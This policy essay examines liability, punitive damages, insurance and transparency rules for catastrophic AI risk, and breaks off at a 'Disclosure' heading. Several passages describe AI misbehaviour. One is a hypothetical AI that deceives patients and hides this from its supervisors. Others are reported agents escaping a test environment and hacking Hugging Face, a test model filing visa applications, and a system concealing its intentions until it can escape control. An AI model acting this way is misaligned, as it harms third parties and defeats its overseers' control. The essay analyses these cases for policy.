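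Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay in full. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, however bad the accident. Suppose courts expect $5 billion of precautions. A company worth $3 trillion would spend $5 billion under negligence to escape liability, but only $4 billion under strict liability. Ball's $800 billion company would spend too little under either rule. Spending $2 billion on precautions and accepting the remaining risk would cost it $3.6 billion on average, less than the $5 billion that reasonable care requires. Negligence also loses its advantage if courts can't tell what reasonable care is, which is often the case with frontier AI.

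The model leaves out some of what executives have at stake, such as their reputations and, in the worst cases, their lives. Weil grants this but doubts that people feel the risk of their own deaths as strongly as they should feel the risk of killing eight billion others.

### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes combining strict liability with a new use of punitive damages, so that companies would pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

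His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and doesn't tell its supervisors. Some patients fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that it released a system that will hurt people to finish a task. With broader goals or more patience, such a system might have done something far worse.

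Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*P / *C*T) × (*E*P / *E*A)

*N* is the expected cost (probability times size) of harms too large for anyone to collect damages for. *C*P is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *C*T is the total compensatory damages the company could expect its system to cause. *E*P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*P is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E*A is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

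Suppose that releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so *N* is $80 billion. Suppose the system also does $400 million of ordinary harm. Injuries to deceived patients account for $100 million, with an *E*P of 1, and billing mistakes account for $300 million, with an *E*P of 0.2. The average *E*P, weighted by damage, is 0.4.

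A patient with $2 million of injuries suffered 1/200 of the ordinary harm, so the patient's punitive damages are $80 billion × 1/200 × 1/0.4, or $1 billion. A hospital that lost $2 million to billing mistakes gets $80 billion × 1/200 × 0.2/0.4, or $200 million. Patients receive $50 billion and victims of the billing mistakes receive $30 billion, which adds up to *N*. If the company fixed only its billing software, it would still owe the whole $80 billion, all of it to the patients, because it can reduce the total only by making a catastrophe less likely.

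Nate Soares would charge a company before it hurt anyone, while Weil would wait for an injury, as courts normally do. But nearly all of the $80 billion is for a disaster that didn't happen, which is hard to reconcile with Adam Thierer's preference for acting on actual harms.

The scheme also fails if the risk is too high. Ball's $800 billion company could pay $80 billion, but if the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, *N* would be $8 trillion and the company would again be judgment-proof. The highest risk it could cover is 1 in 100,000. This is one reason Weil also wants compulsory insurance.

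American law would need to change to allow what Weil wants, which is punitive damages even when a company was neither malicious nor reckless. He doubts that courts would make this change for AI alone, so he thinks legislation is more likely. Companies would also know the rules in advance under a statute, which courts can't offer because they decide only the cases that reach them.

Even a statute would have to satisfy the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages would rarely be acceptable, and the patient in the example gets 500 times. Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution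 set no limit on the size of such awards, so some conservative judges might not object to Weil's numbers.

### A real near miss

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight.

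The attack is close to what Weil had in mind. It did little lasting damage, since the agents seem to have taken mainly the answers to a hacking test. Compensating the victims would therefore barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta is asking for penalties and court orders, not damages. Under Weil's proposal, victims could also have asked a jury to decide how likely the agents were to do something catastrophic, given what OpenAI knew or should have known when it ran the test.

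Experts would give the jury wildly different estimates of the chance of extinction. At one in a billion, OpenAI would owe $80 million, and at one in a million, $80 billion. Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because deterrence depends on how much a company expects to pay. That is reasonable for car accidents, which produce thousands of verdicts. But with only a handful of AI cases, the errors might never average out, and one mistaken jury could bankrupt a company.

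### Causation, misuse and missing warnings

A victim has to know whom to sue. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs of their escape. A small business with poor records might never trace an attack to its source. Once a victim has identified the right company, though, not knowing how its model works may matter less. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without looking at the car's data.

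Responsibility is harder to assign when someone misuses a model, because courts often excuse a defendant if a criminal's deliberate act caused the harm, unless the defendant should have foreseen that act. An AI company that has warned the public about cyberattacks would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one. Gunmakers can foresee crimes too, but in 2005 a Republican Congress protected them from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their guns. Someone who supported that law but wants AI developers held liable for misuse could point out that a developer can watch for criminals using a model on its computers, which a gunmaker can't do with a gun it has sold.

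That answer doesn't work for open-weight models, which people run on their own machines. Filan asked Weil whom a victim could sue if one company trained a model, another adapted it and a third sold it. Weil said the victim could potentially sue all of them, and in most states could collect the full amount from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the others. This helps when the other companies have money. A terrorist who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards probably has none, and the original developer can argue that the terrorist made the dangerous changes. If the developer is Chinese and owns nothing in America, even a victim who wins may collect nothing. Strict liability could then discourage American companies from releasing open models while barely affecting Chinese companies.

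Weil's scheme works least well against a catastrophe that gives no warning. In the drug-trial example, the company could count on some smaller harm occurring. If the chance of a case revealing the danger were only 10%, the punitive damages would have to be ten times as large, or $800 billion, for the company to pay $80 billion on average. At a 1% chance, they would have to be $8 trillion. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control would produce no lawsuits.

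Weil admits this weakness in *The limits of liability* (2024). In reply to a reader, he also acknowledged that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the underlying danger. His formula reduces this incentive by giving more weight to injuries closely connected to the catastrophic risk, but somebody has to measure that connection. Liability therefore seems better suited to misuse and to clumsy agents, which will probably cause small accidents before large ones, than to a patient system that hides its intentions.

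*The limits of liability* adds that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that officials care more about politics than about damages. If the government took over the leading AI companies, as some people on the right fear, it would probably exempt itself from lawsuits.

### Objections from the right

Ball writes that he despises "the idea of judges and juries second-guessing" how other people design algorithms, which he thinks is where American tort law is heading. A jury sees the injured person and the design that failed, but not the people whom the same design helped. It also knows the outcome, which makes almost any accident look easy to foresee. Ball's complaint is consistent with his point about the $5 trillion attack, because lawsuits can interfere too much with ordinary products and still deter catastrophes too little.

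His complaint applies more to negligence and design claims than to strict liability. If a company has to pay for the harm whatever precautions it took, nobody needs to judge its design. However, a jury applying Weil's formula would have to judge the chance of a disaster that never happened, which is even harder than judging a design.

Others on the right worry about trial lawyers, who usually work for a share of what their clients win. A third of an $80 billion award would be about $27 billion. By the logic of public choice theory, lawyers with that much at stake will lobby for more liability, just as companies lobby for less. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, has endorsed a bill to make AI companies easier to sue. One remedy is to send most punitive damages to the public treasury. Several states already take a share. The company would pay the same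 amount, so the deterrent would be just as strong.

Lawsuits can also turn into regulation. In 1998 the big tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $200 billion and restrict their advertising, although Congress had passed no such law. Bonta wants a court to issue orders to OpenAI, so a judge could end up deciding how the company tests its models. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on June 1, bringing ten claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). People who prefer courts to regulatory agencies may find lawsuits less appealing when a state official brings them.

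Liability can drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led most American manufacturers to stop making it, and in 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund to replace most such suits. A company that must pay for all the harm it does but collects only part of the benefit may abandon a product that does more good than harm. Weil thinks that AI developers and their customers get most of the benefits of better models while strangers bear most of the risk. That is plausible for an agent that writes software, but less so for one that discovers a cure and benefits everyone.

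### The AI LEAD and RISE Acts

In September 2025 Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley made a comparison with toy cars, saying that parents can sue the maker of a toy car if it breaks and injures their child. Three months earlier Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced the RISE Act to protect some developers from lawsuits.

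| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Individuals, groups and attorneys general can sue developers in federal court | Developers are immune when a licensed professional uses AI to serve a client and it makes an error |
| What developers must do | No set steps, but they pay if a defect causes harm | Publish how they tested and instructed the model, and describe its known failures |
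| Users' responsibility | Liable like developers if they substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Doctors, lawyers and other professionals stay responsible for their advice |
| Main limits | Plaintiffs must prove that the product caused the harm | No immunity for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud |
| Status | Introduced, with no passage | In the Senate Commerce Committee, with no passage |

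The AI LEAD Act has some useful answers to the problems of proof and payment. PolicyRisk notes that a court could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself, as Lior suggests for the self-driving car. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a victim can sue the business that used the system if the developer is insolvent or out of reach. Businesses would then have a reason to avoid developers that can't pay. But in a $5 trillion disaster, most of these businesses couldn't pay the damages either.

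The act has no equivalent of Weil's charge for disasters that almost happened. It would apply to harm that occurred before it passed, which might help people whom AI has already injured. But retroactive liability can't deter what companies have already done, and it conflicts with the classical liberal principle that people should know the law before they act. The act would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Libertarians generally want buyers and sellers to settle such terms themselves, but they have less reason to object when the victims are strangers who never agreed to the terms, as most victims of a catastrophe would be.

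In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Jack Nicastro calls the act part of a "new legal and regulatory regime" that would set back American AI. He is right that it would create new grounds for suing in federal court. But it would require no licenses or approvals, and a developer whose products hurt nobody would owe nothing. That makes it much closer to free-market principles than most of Hawley's ideas.

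Lummis says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that her bill "doesn’t create blanket immunity for AI", and the text of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) supports her. The immunity would not cover a criminal's cyberattack or an agent's escape. To keep it, developers would have to publish the hidden instructions they give their models, except for trade secrets unrelated to safety, and update their documents within 30 days of finding a serious new failure.

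But the RISE Act could remove some of the smaller cases that Weil needs. If doctors used an AI system to run a drug trial and the system deceived their patients, the developer might be immune unless it had been reckless. Courts would have to decide whether people in a trial count as the doctors' "clients". The act gives up some lawsuits in return for more openness. That is a good trade if doctors can catch the system's errors, but a worse one if the errors are early signs of a system nobody can control.

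Two more senators, Democrat Peter Welch and independent Angus King, cosponsored the AI LEAD Act in March 2026. The RISE Act has not moved beyond committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of the AI bills it follows as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images posted without consent. Both liability bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

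### After the July attack

Hawley went further after the attack on Hugging Face. By October 1, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). When Hawley announced his plans, he said developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Criminal liability matters here because hacking laws often require proof of intent, and an agent may break into a computer without anyone having intended it.

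Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so careful companies would have little to fear. Recklessness is also usually required for punitive damages, so a plaintiff who won under Hawley's standard would already have overcome one obstacle to Weil's scheme. Ohm urged the senators to adopt strict liability instead. Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

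Democrats have their own proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty to design safe AI products, with a role for federal courts.

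The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or severe disruption to critical infrastructure. These thresholds would spare companies from lawsuits over small mistakes, which Ball would probably welcome. But they would also exclude near misses like the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that expects to pay only after a catastrophe is in the situation Shavell analyzes.

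The courts may act before Congress does. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack on September 29, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group accuses OpenAI of knowing the agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the group can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care, and the court may not need to decide whether AI should fall under strict liability, as dynamite and tigers do.

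## Can insurance put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

Gabriel Weil wants the law to make AI companies carry insurance, because a company has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Free-market writers have another reason to like the idea, since an insurer that may have to pay for an accident acts somewhat like a safety regulator but risks its own money, and customers who dislike its rules can look for another insurer.

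### Insurance as private regulation

An insurer can inspect customers before selling them a policy, require precautions, charge careful customers less and drop those who become reckless. American electrical safety developed partly this way, after insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) hope that insurers will do something similar for AI agents.

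By withdrawing cover, insurers can stop an activity that no law forbids. After the September 11 attacks, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Many bank loans required that cover, so airlines grounded planes and developers halted large construction projects.

Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer of AI agents, asked when insurers do enough to reduce risk that they outweigh this effect. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have led companies to pollute more, whereas insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them safer. Insurers inspect a customer more closely when one accident could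 cost the insurer more than $100 million.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and generous terms while enforcing their security requirements loosely. By reimbursing ransoms, they may also have helped finance the hackers. Trout's explanation, which free-market writers may find uncomfortable, is that competition can weaken private regulation. An insurer that spends money making a customer safer can lose that customer to a rival with lower premiums. Insurers can also save money by hiring better lawyers instead of preventing harm, which is one reason he prefers strict liability.

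### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers need to know roughly how often losses happen. They also need most customers' losses to be independent of one another, and they need to be able to survive the largest possible loss.

Nobody knows how often AI catastrophes will happen, because there have not been any. Insurers usually enter a new market with small policies and raise the limits as claims come in. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work for AI, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which makes last year's claims a poor guide to current risks. Insurers can instead test the models and reason about how an accident might unfold, as they do for nuclear plants. In Trout's case studies, this worked fairly well when insurers knew what to look for, but they completely failed to anticipate the September 11 attacks and the business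 closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. They would probably also be unprepared for a model that escaped control in a way nobody had imagined.

A large pool of customers is safer to insure than a small one when their accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI accident this year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims and will almost never get more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough. If all the companies run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average cost is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes $10 billion. The real market already partly resembles the second case, because three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

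The size of the loss is the hardest problem. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and Trout and colleagues call disasters costing over $50 billion "all but uninsurable" in ordinary private markets. COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States alone. Better testing might give insurers a rough idea of the odds of an AI catastrophe, but they still couldn't cover a loss that large.

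### A premium for every American

Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the United States, about 343 million people. The Department of Transportation, which has to decide which safety rules are worth their cost, values a statistical life at about $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The fair annual premium, before the insurer adds anything for expenses or profit, is

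343 million × $13.7 million × 1/10,000 ≈ $470 billion.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing that November, or $68 billion a year at that pace. The premium would be about seven times that annual figure. If the company could spend a tenth of its revenue on this insurance, it could afford the cover only if the annual risk were below about 1 in 700,000.

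No insurer could pay out on such a policy anyway. Trout puts the total surplus of American property and casualty insurers (the capital they hold beyond what they owe) at about $1.1 trillion. The loss would be more than 4,000 times as large, and about 80,000 deaths would use up the whole surplus. Weil told Filan that "no plausible insurance policy" would cover an accident that killed a million people.

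Insurers would charge far less to cover the same risk under a policy they could honor. An insurer that promises to pay at most $20 billion expects to lose $2 million a year on a 1 in 10,000 chance. It would charge more than that because it is unsure of the odds. Trout thinks insurers might demand over 10% of the limit for a risk this new, or over $2 billion a year. But both prices depend on what the insurer might have to pay, so the premium would be no higher for a catastrophe that could kill a thousand times as many people. If everyone died, nobody would claim even the $20 billion, which is why Nate Soares wants companies to pay the people they endanger in advance.

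Insurance therefore does little about the judgment-proof problem at the biggest companies. A company worth $800 billion that buys a $20 billion policy can pay for $820 billion of damage. Trout expects most of the benefit to come from a knowledgeable outsider with money at stake, who can push back when founders are overconfident or rushing to beat a competitor. He also expects precautions against insurable disasters to make extinction less likely, insofar as the two risks are related.

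Trout suggests that the government charge a risk-based premium for losses that nobody can insure, though he concedes that for extinction this would really be a tax. Readers of Hayek will ask how officials could know the right rate. The charge would be $470 billion if the risk is 1 in 10,000, but $4.7 billion if it is 1 in a million.

### Hanson's "foom liability"

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to charge companies for near misses. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, but he looked for a rule that would help a lot if the danger is real and do little harm if it isn't.

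He noticed that the scenario needs many unusual things to happen together. The system has to find a huge, secret improvement, its values have to change without its owners noticing or acting, and it has to hide its plans or resist anyone who tries to stop it. For every case where all of this happens, there should be many more where only some of it does, such as an AI that tries to deceive its owners and gets caught. If these near misses cost companies money, and the closest ones cost the most, companies will also work harder to avoid the full scenario.

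Hanson would make companies strictly liable, because nobody can yet say what reasonable care would be. A company would owe damages, *D*, of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum above zero, so that even a harmless escape costs something, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of the following eight conditions that helped to cause the harm:

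- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

A company would have to carry insurance to prove it could pay. Hanson later added that most of the money beyond the victims' losses should go to a much wider group.

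He left others to choose *M* and *F*, and their choice matters a great deal. Suppose an accident does $10 million of harm and *M* is also $10 million.

| Conditions that contributed | Damages if *F* is 2 | Damages if *F* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $80 million | $500 million |
| 4 | $320 million | $12.5 billion |
| 6 | $1.3 billion | $313 billion |
| 8 | $5.1 billion | $7.8 trillion |

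Under Weil's formula, a jury has to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Hanson's jury would only have to count the features of the actual accident. But somebody still has to guess how dangerous those features are in order to set *F*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Soares leads and one of the best-known believers in foom, said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. Another reader first took it for a near-total ban on AGI, then decided it would be a modest improvement on a ban or a pause. He suggested requiring the most ambitious companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

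A skeptic objected that the law compensates people for harms, not risks, and that nobody had described a harm short of extinction that victims could sue over. The attack on Hugging Face has since caused such a harm, and a court might find that three or four of Hanson's conditions contributed to it, including the agents' wide range of tasks and OpenAI's allegedly poor monitoring.

But two of the conditions on the list are now common, since companies sell agents that do a wide range of tasks to anyone who wants one. With *F* at 5, those two conditions alone could multiply the damages for an ordinary billing mistake by 25, so the rule would no longer be cheap if foom is impossible. Legislators would have to drop the common conditions or give them less weight.

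The insurance requirement is also hard to meet. In the example, a fifth condition would raise the damages to $62.5 billion, about three times the most that anyone can insure. Hanson's scheme would also need an exception in states such as California and New York, which forbid insurers to pay punitive damages on the theory that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers struggled to cover plants because a meltdown could do so much damage (R Street Institute, 2019). In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps what the industry can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the layers of cover.

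| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if the pool is too small | Up to 5% more, or about $0.8 billion |
| Anything further | Nobody automatically | Congress decides |

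The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total liability cap at about $16.3 billion. After a serious release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims can collect without proving negligence. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, and no American accident has yet required money from the industry pool.

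Libertarians have long called the cap a subsidy. The Cato Institute described it as a government privilege that the industry would struggle to operate without, and the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) complained that the industry gets the rewards while everyone else bears the risks. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from AIER, another free-market institute, calls nuclear power "a government-enabled industry".

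Anthony Heyes explained in a Cato Institute magazine article (2002) that reactor owners gain every year from not having to insure against the worst accidents, even if those accidents never happen, just as you would gain if the government paid for your car insurance, whether or not you crashed. One study had valued this benefit at up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes and a coauthor corrected a mistake in the study and got about a tenth as much. He warned readers against both numbers because the method assumed that the insurer knew the true odds. He guessed that the subsidy was worth between half a cent and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a range too wide to establish whether it is large or small.

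Free-market economists draw different conclusions. An economist writing for Econlib (2005) thought a regulator could probably balance the costs of nuclear safety better than lawsuits could. Lynne Kiesling replied that she doubted a central authority under political pressure could do it. Heyes shared her skepticism about regulators but noted that capping liability leaves safety largely to them. Price-Anderson is therefore weak evidence that insurance can replace regulation, because federal inspectors have monitored the reactors throughout.

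The industry pool is the part of nuclear insurance most worth copying. Each owner may have to pay for another owner's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Five AI developers could match the $15 billion pool by promising $3 billion each. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that insurers covering such large risks will almost certainly have to pool their money, which removes the competition that weakened cyber insurance. But the pool collects only after an accident, when developers might be unable to pay. Utilities can usually keep selling electricity after another company's meltdown, but an AI catastrophe might ruin several developers just as their payments came due.

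CSIS warns that the comparison with nuclear power has limits, because reactors are in known places under one regulator, while thousands of businesses build the same AI model into their products. This objection is strongest for a defect that causes many ordinary losses at once. It is weaker for an agent that escapes from the company developing it, because the escape starts in one place, as a meltdown does.

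The American cap on nuclear liability is a poor model for AI. In Dean Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, it would cut the developer's share of the harm from 16% to about 0.3%. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damage, according to the Congressional Research Service, while liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

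### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance predates generative AI and doesn't mention it, so insurers may owe money for losses they never priced. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses, exclude others, and leave some in doubt under older policies.

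Many large insurers responded by seeking permission to exclude AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among them, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Standard wording for these exclusions took effect in January 2026. W.R. Berkley's own version applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentions AI. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its new power to exclude AI. In July the company behind the standard wording confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

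Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. Munich Re sells a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for failures such as made-up answers, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC's customers must meet a standard called AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check them every quarter. These checks are the AI market's closest equivalent to nuclear insurers' inspections, although AIUC helps set the standard and also profits from selling the policies.

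None of these policies would cover a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, which would pay for about 22 deaths at $13.7 million each. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

Insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage also mostly affects companies that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. CSIS argues that many businesses treat uninsurable activities as forbidden, so a small company might give up on AI. But a frontier developer can cover its own losses and keep training models. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

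### Compulsory cover and a federal backstop

Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout would apply such a rule only to the few companies at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and could not buy it from its own subsidiary. He hopes the companies would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because members who pay for one another's accidents have good reason to watch one another.

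Free-market writers have reasons to hesitate about mandatory insurance. If a company can't operate without cover and no insurer will sell it any, insurers are in effect issuing licenses. A mutual insurer owned by the leading developers could also set harsh terms for newcomers, creating the kind of regulatory moat that Adam Thierer fears. Barring the mutual from turning away applicants would reduce this danger, but it would also remove the insurer's strongest sanction.

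Catastrophe bonds would involve more of the market. They pay investors high interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so a bond's price would reflect how likely thousands of people think the disaster is. That should appeal to admirers of Hayek. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be very informative, because outsiders know far less than AI companies do about the risks, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

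They also want the government to cover losses beyond what developers and insurers can pay. In return, the government could require better security and share the results of its classified tests with insurers. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, with industry paying for losses before the government does. Both prefer this approach to the federal terrorism insurance program, which Trout and colleagues call "a straight subsidy" and suspect of encouraging carelessness. Critics of Price-Anderson would make much the same objection to any backstop that didn't charge for the risk.

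Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, think the worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. Their view is plausible for chatbots that give customers bad advice. But insurers have sold cyber insurance since the late 1990s, and the vast majority of policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

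## Which transparency and testing rules fit these principles?

Insurers need to know something about a danger to price it, and courts need to know what a developer did to judge whether it was careless. Transparency and testing rules could supply some of this knowledge before an accident happens. Writers on the right judge such rules largely by how much they coerce companies, so the table starts with the least coercive.

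| Measure | What the company must do | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep its promises, with no legal penalty if it doesn't | White House accord of September 2026 |
| Required disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report serious accidents | California's SB 53 |
| Private audits | Let an outside body check its work | Dean Ball's plan |
| Pre-release review | Let officials test a model before the public gets it | June 2026 executive order (voluntary); Hawley-Blumenthal bill (compulsory) |
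| Licensing | Get the government's permission to release a model | No federal law |

### Promises

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. A separate internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should hear from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

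Free-market writers can accept the accord easily because it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also addresses loss of control, even though Trump had just called AI risk a hoax. The six companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", as models from four of them had done during tests.

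Nobody can enforce the accord, whereas a constitution restrains powerful people because courts and voters can enforce it. Trump nonetheless described the accord as "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Congress might later turn into law. Adam Smith warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public. Anyone who shares Adam Thierer's fear of regulatory moats has reason to watch these meetings, since six companies could draft the rules for their future competitors.

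*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The State Department said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. After that incident, the task force took its first action, telling companies to report any rogue behavior and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

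The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they discussed no new laws or rules when they formally met on October 15. They have until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Meanwhile, they are building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and jailbreaks, and have asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

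On December 3 the companies agreed that by the end of the year each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Each will also have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work. The promise about boards is vaguer, since the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Still, the public will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, which nobody could do in September.

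### Disclosure

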